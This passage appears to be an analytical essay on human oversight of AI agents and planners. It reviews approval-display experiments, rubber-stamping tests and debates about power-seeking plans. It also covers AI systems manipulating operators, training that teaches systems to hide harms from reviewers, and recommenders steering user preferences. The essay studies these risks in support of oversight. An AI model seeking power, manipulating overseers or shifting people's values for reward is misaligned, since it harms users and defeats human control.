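People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, a pattern called *automation bias*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a review of research on oversight, describes this as one of several effects that make it harder for a person to supervise an AI agent. People are also more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Routine decisions encourage quick, habitual thinking, and people don't easily switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should design for these limits, for example by adding pauses and rotating reviewers.

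Sometimes the person couldn't have judged the request even with full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

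Better prompts should help with requests like these. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much they help. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

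The researchers had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions using one of four displays. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
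| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Only 20 people, all unpaid volunteers, used each display. Every other request they saw was unsafe, so they had much more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one unsafe request a month.

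Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The display also requires people to trust whoever writes the statement of the consequence. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could cause automation bias, and they linked each statement to the events behind it so people could check it. Their experiment used only correct statements, so it did not test the effect of wrong ones.

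### Editing a plan is not the same as controlling it

An obvious remedy is to let people change a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. An assistant built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, wrote a step-by-step plan for each task. Three plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans before the assistant carried them out.

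Participants who couldn't edit the plans said whether they trusted each one to produce a correct outcome. On average across tasks, they trusted both the flawed and the correct plans 87 per cent of the time, so their approval was almost no help in telling good plans from bad ones. Some of that trust was reasonable, because the assistant often completed the credit card task correctly despite its flawed plan. But one plan for a currency exchange combined two transactions in a single step, so the assistant always missed one of them, and more than 80 per cent of these participants still trusted that plan.

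Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, and together they deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times. Yet the average quality of the plans fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Editing improved the currency plan a little but made all three correct plans worse. Letting people correct the assistant while it carried out the trip plan helped more, raising the success rate from about 6 per cent to 23 per cent, perhaps because they could see a particular itinerary that didn't match the request.

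The number of edits made these people look firmly in charge. But He and colleagues gave everyone the same tasks with fixed correct answers, so the experiment measures how well people fix mistakes, not how well they impose their own aims. People might do better when they rewrite a plan to suit an unusual preference, because they know that preference better than anyone else.

### What a rejection rate leaves out

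The share of proposals that people reject depends partly on how good the proposals are. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of them. A council that decides by tossing a coin rejects about half of the plans it receives but has no control over which ones go ahead.

A higher rejection rate also doesn't mean that people are catching more of the bad proposals. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and people behave as they did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Out of 1,000 requests, users of the best display would reject about 148, of which only about 8 would be unsafe. A manager who saw rejections rise after introducing that display would mostly be seeing people refuse legitimate requests.

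Users also look more active when the analyst counts sessions with at least one rejection instead of the share of prompts rejected. A user who rejects 3 per cent of prompts at random has a 78 per cent chance of rejecting at least one in a session of 50.

People can also exercise control without rejecting any prompts, for example by approving everything in advance and then stopping the agent halfway through. The news site The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, more experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

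A chooser who approves every plan may be willing to sign anything, or may strongly constrain a proposer that offers only what it expects to be approved. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules subordinates as one way to measure real authority, but warn that the count misses projects that subordinates never propose because they expect a refusal. In Romer and Rosenthal's budget model, the chooser accepts every offer, yet when the chooser's ideal budget changes, the offer changes by twice as much.

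### Tests for rubber-stamping

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that human review can become ineffective long before any failure is visible, so waiting for something to go wrong is a poor way to find out which of these is happening. Review time is also a weak guide. Ten minutes is too short to study a 600-page plan, but a longer review isn't necessarily a better one. In the display experiment, people took longer with the chronological log than with the rearranged facts and still approved more unsafe requests.

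A more direct test is to plant a bad option, as Anthropic did. The council's staff could add a plan in which the last bus leaves the hospital before the evening shift ends, and withdraw it before any decision takes effect. Staff can learn a lot from a few such plans. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of them would miss two in a row only 1 per cent of the time, while one who catches 14 per cent would miss two in a row about 74 per cent of the time. Staff can also plant a false sentence in the summary of a good plan, which is close to the follow-up experiment Hossain and colleagues recommend.

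But planted options mainly test for mistakes that any council would want to avoid. A council could catch all of them and still let the planner decide how much speed to give up for access. To check for this, the council can swap the recommendation. Suppose two planners agree on the facts but weigh speed and access differently, so one recommends the express bus and the other the orbital buses. Staff show each recommendation to a random half of the group, with identical descriptions of both plans. If 70 per cent choose the express bus when it is recommended and 30 per cent when it isn't, the recommendation changes about 40 choices in every 100. Both halves see the same facts, so the difference reflects the planners' priorities.

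The remaining test is whether people with different aims choose differently from the same plans. Before seeing the plans, each councillor could write down how much speed they would give up for better access. If eight in ten of those who put access first choose the orbital buses, and only two in ten of those who put speed first do, their aims are clearly influencing their votes. If the figures are eight and seven in ten, something else is deciding the result. The plans have to differ in speed and access, or even an attentive council will seem not to care about either.

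Councillors with different priorities may also differ in other ways, such as how much they know about buses. To control for these differences, staff could randomly assign people to choose for one of two imaginary towns, one that needs faster commutes and one where many residents have no car. People may follow an assigned aim more carefully than their own, so this exercise probably overstates how much aims affect choices. If the choices still hardly differ between the towns, the approvals are close to a rubber stamp, even if the group sends many plans back.

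## Plans that people cannot check

An attentive council can usually tell whether a transport plan would do serious harm, because people have long experience with buses and ring roads. But supporters of AI planners also hope to use them for goals that no human team knows how to reach, such as curing cancer. Some researchers argue that a plan powerful enough to achieve such a goal is dangerous in itself, even if the AI only writes it and people carry it out.

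### A random plan that works

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written down, weighted by length. The only thing known about the plan is that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation (simulating a human brain on a computer at high speed). Bensinger thinks that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

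Bensinger locates the danger "in the task itself" and not in the character of whoever performs it. Achieving something so difficult usually requires building up enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering as many resources as possible and removing anything that might interfere. Researchers call such steps *instrumentally convergent*, meaning that they help with almost any goal. People depend on resources that the plan could use, and they might interfere with it, for example by building a rival AI system.

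A smaller example is a plan guaranteed to get every resident to work within ten minutes. Many plans would guarantee this, including ones that move people by force or close every workplace that is too far away. Only a few would let people keep their current homes and jobs.

### Asking for a cure for cancer

Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* retells a conversation in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth applies the same idea to an oracle. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Nobody has yet chosen or carried out any of them. He expects most of the plans that might work to involve acquiring resources in ways that conflict with human values. Seeking power is a simple strategy that takes far fewer bits to describe than human values do.

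Raemon argues that an optimistic researcher who offers to read the plans and throw out the bad ones may not be able to tell which are bad, and would have to read a great many to find a good one. Wentworth thinks people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half reasonable. If only one working plan in 1,000 were acceptable, 100 random working plans would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one. If only one in a million were acceptable, the chance would be one in 10,000.

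In a written conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a system that only writes plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, asked how the system would select the plans it showed them. If a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, he argued, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email. He thought the danger depended on how hard the plan was to find. A one-line program that tells someone to go and save the world is safe, but it does none of the difficult work of finding a plan.

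Yudkowsky also holds that people couldn't verify such a system's most consequential proposals. A plan beyond human ability probably relies on facts its readers don't know, and those facts may also determine its side effects. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls this claim about verification "probably wrong and clearly overconfident".

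### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that most plans for reaching a very hard goal use means that people would reject, that the AI system's search doesn't strongly favour the acceptable plans, and that reviewers can't pick out the harmful ones. Bensinger's thought experiment directly supports only the first assumption.

A calculation shows how much the other two matter. In the earlier experiment on approval displays, volunteers with the best display approved about 86 per cent of legitimate requests and 24 per cent of unsafe ones. The table applies those rates to plans and gives the chance that an approved plan is harmful. The last column assumes reviewers who approve only 1 per cent of harmful plans.

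| Share of proposed plans that are harmful | Reviewers approve 24% of harmful plans | Reviewers approve 1% of harmful plans |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 54% |
| 50% | 22% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.01% |

If 99 per cent of the proposals are harmful, even the sharper reviewers approve more harmful plans than harmless ones, whereas the weaker reviewers do well if only 1 per cent are harmful. So a developer may gain more by steering the search towards acceptable plans than by improving the review.

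These figures probably overstate how well reviewers perform. The volunteers judged short requests, and the best display showed them the facts they needed. If harmful plans look exactly like harmless ones, approved plans are harmful as often as proposed ones.

### Whether AI systems search at random

Bensinger argues that machine learning was on track to produce systems that resemble randomly sampled plans more than the plans of a civilisation of brilliant people, though he doesn't claim that developers literally draw plans at random. He extends this to systems trained to imitate humans, arguing that a program can model people without working the way they do, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud. But he wasn't sure that systems like GPT could ever become capable of something like inventing whole-brain emulation.

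For ordinary planning, the comparison with random sampling seems wrong. A language model asked to improve a city's transport will suggest trams and bus lanes, which are a tiny part of everything that could work and the kind of thing people would suggest. The earlier studies of films and software found that models often favour popular or familiar options. This narrows the range of plans they propose, but it also makes those plans less likely to include a destructive step that no person would consider. It's no guarantee, because human writing also describes plenty of crimes and conquests.

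The evidence is weaker for plans beyond human ability, because the model has no human examples to copy. Christiano thinks progress in language models up to 2022 was significant evidence that training AI to imitate human thought could remain economically competitive when AI becomes transformative, and he put the chance of this at perhaps 50 per cent. If developers instead reward models for whatever works, the models' plans may differ more from human ones.

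### The training dilemma

Suppose developers train a planner by scoring its plans for curing cancer. If they reward effectiveness, training favours any step that helps, including ruthless ones that the score doesn't penalise. If they reward plans that look good to reviewers, training also favours plans whose faults the reviewers miss.

Ngo expected Yudkowsky to object that feedback on plans might teach a system to produce plans that get good feedback instead of plans that are good. Yudkowsky replied that even if developers avoided this problem, the danger would remain because the system would still be searching for plans that steer the world towards a high score. Drexler's conditional objective has the same limitation. It scores a plan as if people had already accepted it, which removes the reward for persuasion but still rewards ruthless effectiveness.

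Requiring plans to be both effective and attractive doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a system produces 1,000 effective plans, of which 990 are harmful. The weaker reviewers in the table would approve about 238 of the harmful plans and 9 of the harmless ones. A system trained on their approvals would mostly learn from harmful plans that look acceptable. Repeated training could produce worse results than a single review, because the system can learn which harms the reviewers tend to miss.

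Ngo asked whether training could at least get a system to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1 per cent of its time working out how to kill its operators.

Christiano accepts part of the dilemma. He thinks there is probably no reward that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as possible. But he sees many methods between copying each step of human reasoning and rewarding only the final outcome. He expects early transformative systems to train on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine the skills they learn to carry out large projects. In cancer research, one system might predict how a molecule will bind to a protein while another analyses trial data. People would check each result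 and would not have to score a complete plan for curing cancer.

Yudkowsky doubts that harmless skills stay separate from dangerous ones. In his analogy, a system trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue cars, because the tasks have so much in common. This is a good reason not to assume that a system trained on safe tasks lacks dangerous abilities. But it doesn't show that the system will use those abilities, and Yudkowsky distinguishes being unable to drive blue cars from refusing to drive them.

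### Where the danger begins

In a comment on Raemon's dialogue, Ngo asked what happens to the argument when other tasks replace the cure for cancer. His list was:

- winning a chess game against a grandmaster
- writing a Shakespeare-level poem
- solving the Riemann hypothesis
- founding a billion-dollar company
- curing cancer
- founding a ten-trillion-dollar company
- taking over the USA
- solving the alignment problem
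- taking over the galaxy.

Ngo thought the argument clearly fails for chess and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it works for the galaxy. Its structure is the same in each case, so whether it works for cancer must depend on something else.

One commenter suggested that a task becomes more dangerous as it gets harder and more entangled with the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a billion-dollar company is both hard and entangled. Ngo found this sensible, but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

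Others argued that even chess isn't a safe task to give a sufficiently powerful system, which might drug the grandmaster to be sure of winning. Ngo replied that he was asking about the first AI able to do each task, not the most powerful AI that could ever do it. Evolution shaped people to compete for power much more than to do mathematics or science. He therefore thought that AI might surpass people at many intellectual tasks while remaining much less inclined or able to take over the world.

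On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. As Ngo had guessed, no catastrophe followed, so a task's difficulty alone can't make its solution dangerous.

The result is less decisive against Yudkowsky, because he had treated mathematics as a possible exception. In 2021 he said that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem somewhat beyond human reach could save the world, building a system to find it would be a plausible approach. But he was imagining a shallow system trained specifically on proofs, and Claude is a general-purpose model, so the result gives some support to Ngo's view that a system can become very good at science without becoming dangerous in the way Yudkowsky expects. It is much weaker evidence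 about work on companies or cancer, which requires acting in the world.

### Why a proof doesn't need a reader

The Riemann proof also shows that people can reasonably accept something they don't understand. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that Alpöge published the proof only as source code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Reading the code's 17 million lines at one line per second, without sleeping, would take about 197 days. Yet the day after its release, the Lean community announced that it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

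Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. The check works the same way whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote the steps, and whether or not the author was honest. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that experts still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the right one. But this is much less work than reading the proof, because they need to check only the statement and its definitions.

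Human readers can miss errors in a proof. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a flaw.

Lean can check a mathematical proof, but no equivalent exists for checking a plan to cure cancer. To build one, people would have to state the goal precisely, including everything the plan must not do, and write rules for working out the consequences of each step. Mathematicians can choose their axioms, but these rules would depend on how cells, markets and voters behave, which researchers are still discovering. A proof also only has to establish its theorem, while a plan can achieve its stated goal and still cause terrible harm.

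Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky saw science as more dangerous than theorem-proving because people have to judge the results. Yudkowsky accepted this as one factor, but added that a system doing science has to form hypotheses about the real world and may have to plan experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular effects.

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, outlines an attempt to build the missing checker. People would create a formal model of the relevant parts of the world and formal specifications of what they want, and software would check plans against them. davidad acknowledged that it would be hard for people to build such a model without help, and later replaced this draft with a programme called Safeguarded AI. The approach would also leave people with much more to get right than the Riemann proof did. They had to confirm that a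 short statement meant what they intended, but a model of the world might be too large for anyone to check.

### How far ordinary checking can go

People often check things well without a formal system. Christiano argues that in virtually every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. If he is right, people could judge many plans that they could not have written.

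Wentworth argues in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* that this intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, which are roughly those where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. A program can easily check whether a bus timetable gives every driver a legal break. But to judge whether the timetable is good for the city, reviewers have to know what to ask, and they may not think to ask whether it serves patients leaving the hospital at night.

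Some parts of a plan may be much easier to check than others. A laboratory could test whether a proposed drug kills tumour cells, which is much easier than inventing the drug. It would be much harder to check whether a 20-year programme for producing and distributing the drug would give one company dangerous power. Reviewers' experience with ordinary research may also be a poor guide to plans from a system that has learned what reviewers miss.

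### Explanations and small steps

Drexler's approach uses separate critics and small, bounded steps, so it doesn't depend on checking everything in advance. In a footnote to *The Open Agency Model*, he adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection".

Under that rule, reviewers can reject a plan without proving that it is harmful. They can refuse a cancer plan because nobody has explained why it needs its own power station. But the best plan might be impossible to explain, and a false explanation might be easier to follow than a true one.

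Small steps let people learn from results instead of having to predict them all. Medicine already relies on this. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. Researchers could likewise test an AI-designed cancer drug without understanding exactly how it works. They could try it on cells, then on animals, then on a small group of patients, and stop if the results were bad at any stage.

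This doesn't help if the serious harm comes only at the end or can't be reversed. It can also fail if each step looks acceptable on its own, as in the earlier experiment with the raw invoices. People would need to review the accumulated effects as well as the next step, and remain able to stop.

Nate Soares has a more basic objection to Drexler's AI services model. He argues that if developers divide AI into separate services, either the services will be too limited to matter or one of them will be general enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. Soares wrote this as a reply to an imaginary Drexler and warned that he was probably misunderstanding the proposals he discussed. He also expects less restricted systems to cause a disaster before people using the restricted ones could prevent it.

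Drexler's later essay on open agencies allows arbitrarily capable models to fill any role, which answers Soares's charge that the services would be too limited. But that makes the other half of his objection more important. A capable planner with goals of its own could write a convincing explanation and spread a harmful scheme over many small steps. The safeguards would then depend heavily on critics being capable and independent enough to expose the scheme.

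If the planner has no goals of its own, as Drexler expects, the danger is more likely to come from an incomplete request or an unforeseen side effect. Explanations and small steps are much better for catching those problems. Evidence that current models have stable goals is weak. This favours Drexler for now, but we can't infer from it what a system that writes plans people can't understand would be like.

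If an AI offers a council three plans that nobody can understand, the council can only compare their descriptions. Its preferences can guide the outcome only to the extent that those descriptions are accurate and include everything it would care about. The council could choose to consider only plans that people can understand or safely test in stages. Its preferences would then have more influence, but it might have to give up some goals that only the other plans could achieve.

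## When repeated choices change what people want

So far the council's wants have stayed the same while planners, menus and wording varied, which is a fair assumption for a single vote. But a council might use the same planner for twenty years, and what it wants in the tenth year may depend on the plans it saw in the first. Recommender systems, the programs that decide which posts, videos or articles a person sees, provide the longest record of people choosing freely from menus that a machine writes.

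### The feedback loop

A recommender ranks the available items and shows the user a few of them. The user picks one, and the system uses the pick to improve its next ranking. What the user has seen may also change what they want next. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes this loop mathematically. One list of numbers, u, stands for the user's tastes and another, x, for an item's features. The product u·x is the item's value to the user. The chance of picking an item is proportional to e^(βu·x), so people mostly pick what they value, and do so more consistently when β is high. Their tastes, which the system never observes, then shift to a new u that depends on the old one and on the items shown.

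A system might do better by changing what the user wants. Suppose a news site shows a reader 100 stories a month. The reader has broad interests and the site guesses right about half the time, so a mixed selection gets 50 clicks a month. Celebrity stories get only 40 in the first month, but the reader forms a habit, and they get 80 in the second. Over the two months, celebrity stories get 120 clicks and the mixed selection gets 100.

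| What the site shows | Clicks in month 1 | Clicks in month 2 | Total | Total if the reader's tastes had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed news | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Celebrity stories | 40 | 80 | 120 | 80 |

A system scored one month at a time shows mixed news, because 50 clicks is more than 40, but a system scored on the total across months shows celebrity stories. Steering the reader loses 10 clicks in the first month and gains 30 in every later month, so its advantage grows with the length of the scoring period. Judged by the reader's original tastes, though, the celebrity stories are a fifth worse than the mixed news.

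*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system can predict clicks more accurately either by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. It could make them easier to predict by changing their interests or by driving away the users whose interests it can't guess.

Krueger and colleagues found that rewarding recommenders only for the next click can fail to stop them from changing what users want, even if nobody changes the reward. They trained 20 recommenders side by side on a simulated news site and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although no single recommender looked ahead, selection favoured those whose users had become predictable, and users' interests drifted faster and further than when each recommender learned alone. A company does something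 similar by hand when it runs several versions of a feed for a few months and keeps the one with the most clicks.

The simulation assumed that seeing a story always raises interest in its topic, so some drift was inevitable, but selection increased it. The increase appeared only among recommenders that predicted correctly more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also tried rotating recommenders among separate copies of the site, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. The rotation worked in simpler tests but not on the news site.

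Carroll and colleagues measured how much such steering could harm users. In their simulation, a recommender trained on long-run engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. Judged by users' original tastes, the same picks scored −0.08 for the long-run recommender and 1.99 for the short-sighted one. The short-sighted recommender also pulled users' tastes towards one spot, though less strongly. When the researchers also rewarded the long-run recommender for serving users' original tastes, among other changes, its engagement score fell to 5.28 and its score by those tastes rose to 6.21. They deliberately built a setting that rewards manipulation, so these figures show that the incentive can lead to manipulation but not how often it does so on real sites.

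### What a pick leaves out

A click records only what someone did at that moment, though the news example treats every click as a sign that the reader wanted the story. A reader may open every story about a celebrity divorce, then regret the lost half-hour and wish the site would stop offering such stories, but the site receives the same data as it would from a happy reader. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own model, whose "preferences" explain behaviour in the moment but do not capture what a person wants in the long term.

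A choice from a short menu is even weaker evidence of what people want. In the first transport example, the council that wanted access chose the road-leaning planner's express bus. A planner that learns from that vote will infer that the council likes express buses, although the council would have preferred the orbital network it never saw. The next menu will contain more express buses, and each further vote will seem to confirm the first. This error can occur even if the council's preferences never change.

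### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*) switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. This is good evidence that switching off a ranking algorithm for a few months does little to change people's politics.

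A feed algorithm may have influenced people's political views even if switching it off doesn't change them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching it on and off. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several current issues. For example, 25 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

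Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, which led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was gone. Their chronological feeds showed posts from those accounts and so still reflected the algorithm's earlier recommendations. A council that replaces a planner that favors roads after ten years might likewise see little difference at first, because its roads, contracts and choice of outside experts all date from the old planner's time.

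The effects were modest. The result for switching the feed on comes from about 1,200 people who had turned down X's default feed, so they may be unusual. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

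A more targeted experiment did change how people felt about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Users who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and users who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

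These experiments support one step of the loop, from what people see to what they think. None of them showed a feed learning to change its users because changed users click more. Piccardi and colleagues found some evidence against that in their setting. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, and neither version of the feed significantly changed how much people used X. But if two feeds earn about the same number of clicks and push people's feelings in opposite directions, the click count gives the company no reason to prefer either. People's attitudes then depend on a choice somebody made for other reasons, or on no deliberate choice at all.

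The loop would probably also run much more slowly for a council. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, while a city might choose a transport plan once every few years. A planner that councillors consult every day would be closer to a feed.

### Conversations that shift priorities

Chatbots can influence what a person cares about without recommending anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think and never to suggest an answer. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a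 questionnaire about their values.

Compared with reading, talking with a chatbot shifted people's priorities towards their own interests and away from their ties to others by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of this shift came from people giving more weight to self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. Their concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. The shift was in roughly the same direction for all three chatbots, and people's ratings of the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, which could account for part of the effect.

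The difference had disappeared by the third dilemma, which people tackled without AI. That makes lasting changes in character less of a worry, but a brief shift can still affect decisions. If a council votes at the end of the meeting in which it consulted its planner, a shift that lasts only an hour can affect a ten-year contract. Some effects also last longer when a chatbot is instructed to persuade. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

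*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how an AI assistant's suggestions become a writer's own ideas. It analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. In 829 of them, an assistant built on GPT-3, a much older model than today's, suggested sentences that favoured one side. The more often the assistant raised a topic, the more people wrote about it, even in sentences they typed themselves. Part of this link may run the other way, because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already written.

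Bhat and colleagues also ran new sessions with 19 other writers, then replayed the sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking. When a suggestion appeared, many had stopped working out their own next point and instead checked whether they agreed with the suggestion. One had planned to stress the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Writers still felt in control because they could delete or edit the text. Similarly, a councillor who approves each proposal that isn't wrong could end up with priorities that she agrees with but would not have listed herself.

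### Severe cases in real conversations

Both of those studies gave people a task, but Sharma and colleagues looked at what people did on their own. They used an AI classifier to rate the risk of distortion in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A severe case might involve the assistant confirming a delusion, or a user routinely letting it decide what was right or what to do. They also used the classifier to find signs that a distortion had actually happened. The table combines these counts with rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

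| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential, per 100,000 conversations | Apparent actual distortion, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 76 | 48 |
| Value judgements | 48 | None found |
| Actions | 17 | 18 |

The classifier also checked conversations with moderate potential for distortion, so it can find more cases of apparent distortion of actions than of severe potential. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for this help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and rarely objected to the answers. A rule against pushing people would therefore miss most of these cases.

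The zero for value judgements is hard to interpret because Sharma and colleagues could detect a distorted judgement only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret. Someone whose values have really changed has no reason to regret acting on the new ones. The method is therefore less likely to find a change the more complete it is, so the study can't show how often conversations change what people value.

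### People who feel more capable

Daily users give a much more positive account. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025, mostly in their homes and offices. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. One father had known too little about support for his autistic son to ask the right questions, and now used AI to judge whether clinicians were worth their fees. Even serious errors rarely discouraged people. One business owner kept using her chatbot after it failed to deliver an investor presentation it had promised.

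Google funded the study and employs several of its authors. The researchers also recruited people who already used chatbots every day, which leaves out anyone who had tried them and given up. They warn that people may feel more capable without gaining any new ability, or may gain in the short term while losing skills they will need later. Some participants had the same worry, including one who caught himself reaching for a chatbot to do a simple sum.

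The father's example is still hard to dismiss, because he can now question experts he once had to take on trust. In the council's terms, he has become a better chooser. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study, by contrast, felt in control while the assistant was supplying many of their topics. Someone who feels capable may therefore have made real gains, be strongly influenced by the system, or both.

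The positive and negative findings may partly concern the same people. The people who reported the largest gains to Beacock and colleagues had unstable lives and little support. Sharma and colleagues found that distortion was more likely when users showed signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis or isolation. Someone with nobody else to ask has the most to gain from good advice, but also has the fewest people around who would notice if it were bad.

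### Changed wants and worse wants

A change in what someone wants isn't necessarily a change for the worse. Suppose a councillor learns from the planner that half of the hospital's night staff have no car, and she begins to care about late buses. Her wants have changed because she learned something true and relevant. Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Sharma and colleagues also don't count a change in behaviour, or deference to an expert, as harmful in itself.

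Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing a person's new tastes with some "safe" baseline and looking more closely when the gap is large. One baseline is what the person wanted at the start, but a system that used it would treat all learning as harmful. Another is what the person would have come to want if the menus had been random. Random transport plans would mostly be useless, so a council would need a different comparison, such as a group of residents who had seen plans from several planners over the same years.

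The earlier definition of sensitivity to the proposer misses this kind of influence because it holds the chooser's wants fixed. In the transport example, the express bus helped 8,000 residents without cars and the orbital network helped 45,000, so the planner's lean made a difference of 37,000. Suppose ten years of menus from the road-leaning planner lead the council to care most about commuting times. It then picks the ring road, which helps only 2,000 of these residents, and the difference grows to 43,000. If w(l) is what the council comes to want after years with a planner that leans l, the full effect of the lean is the distance from O(w(l), l) to O(w(l′), l′).

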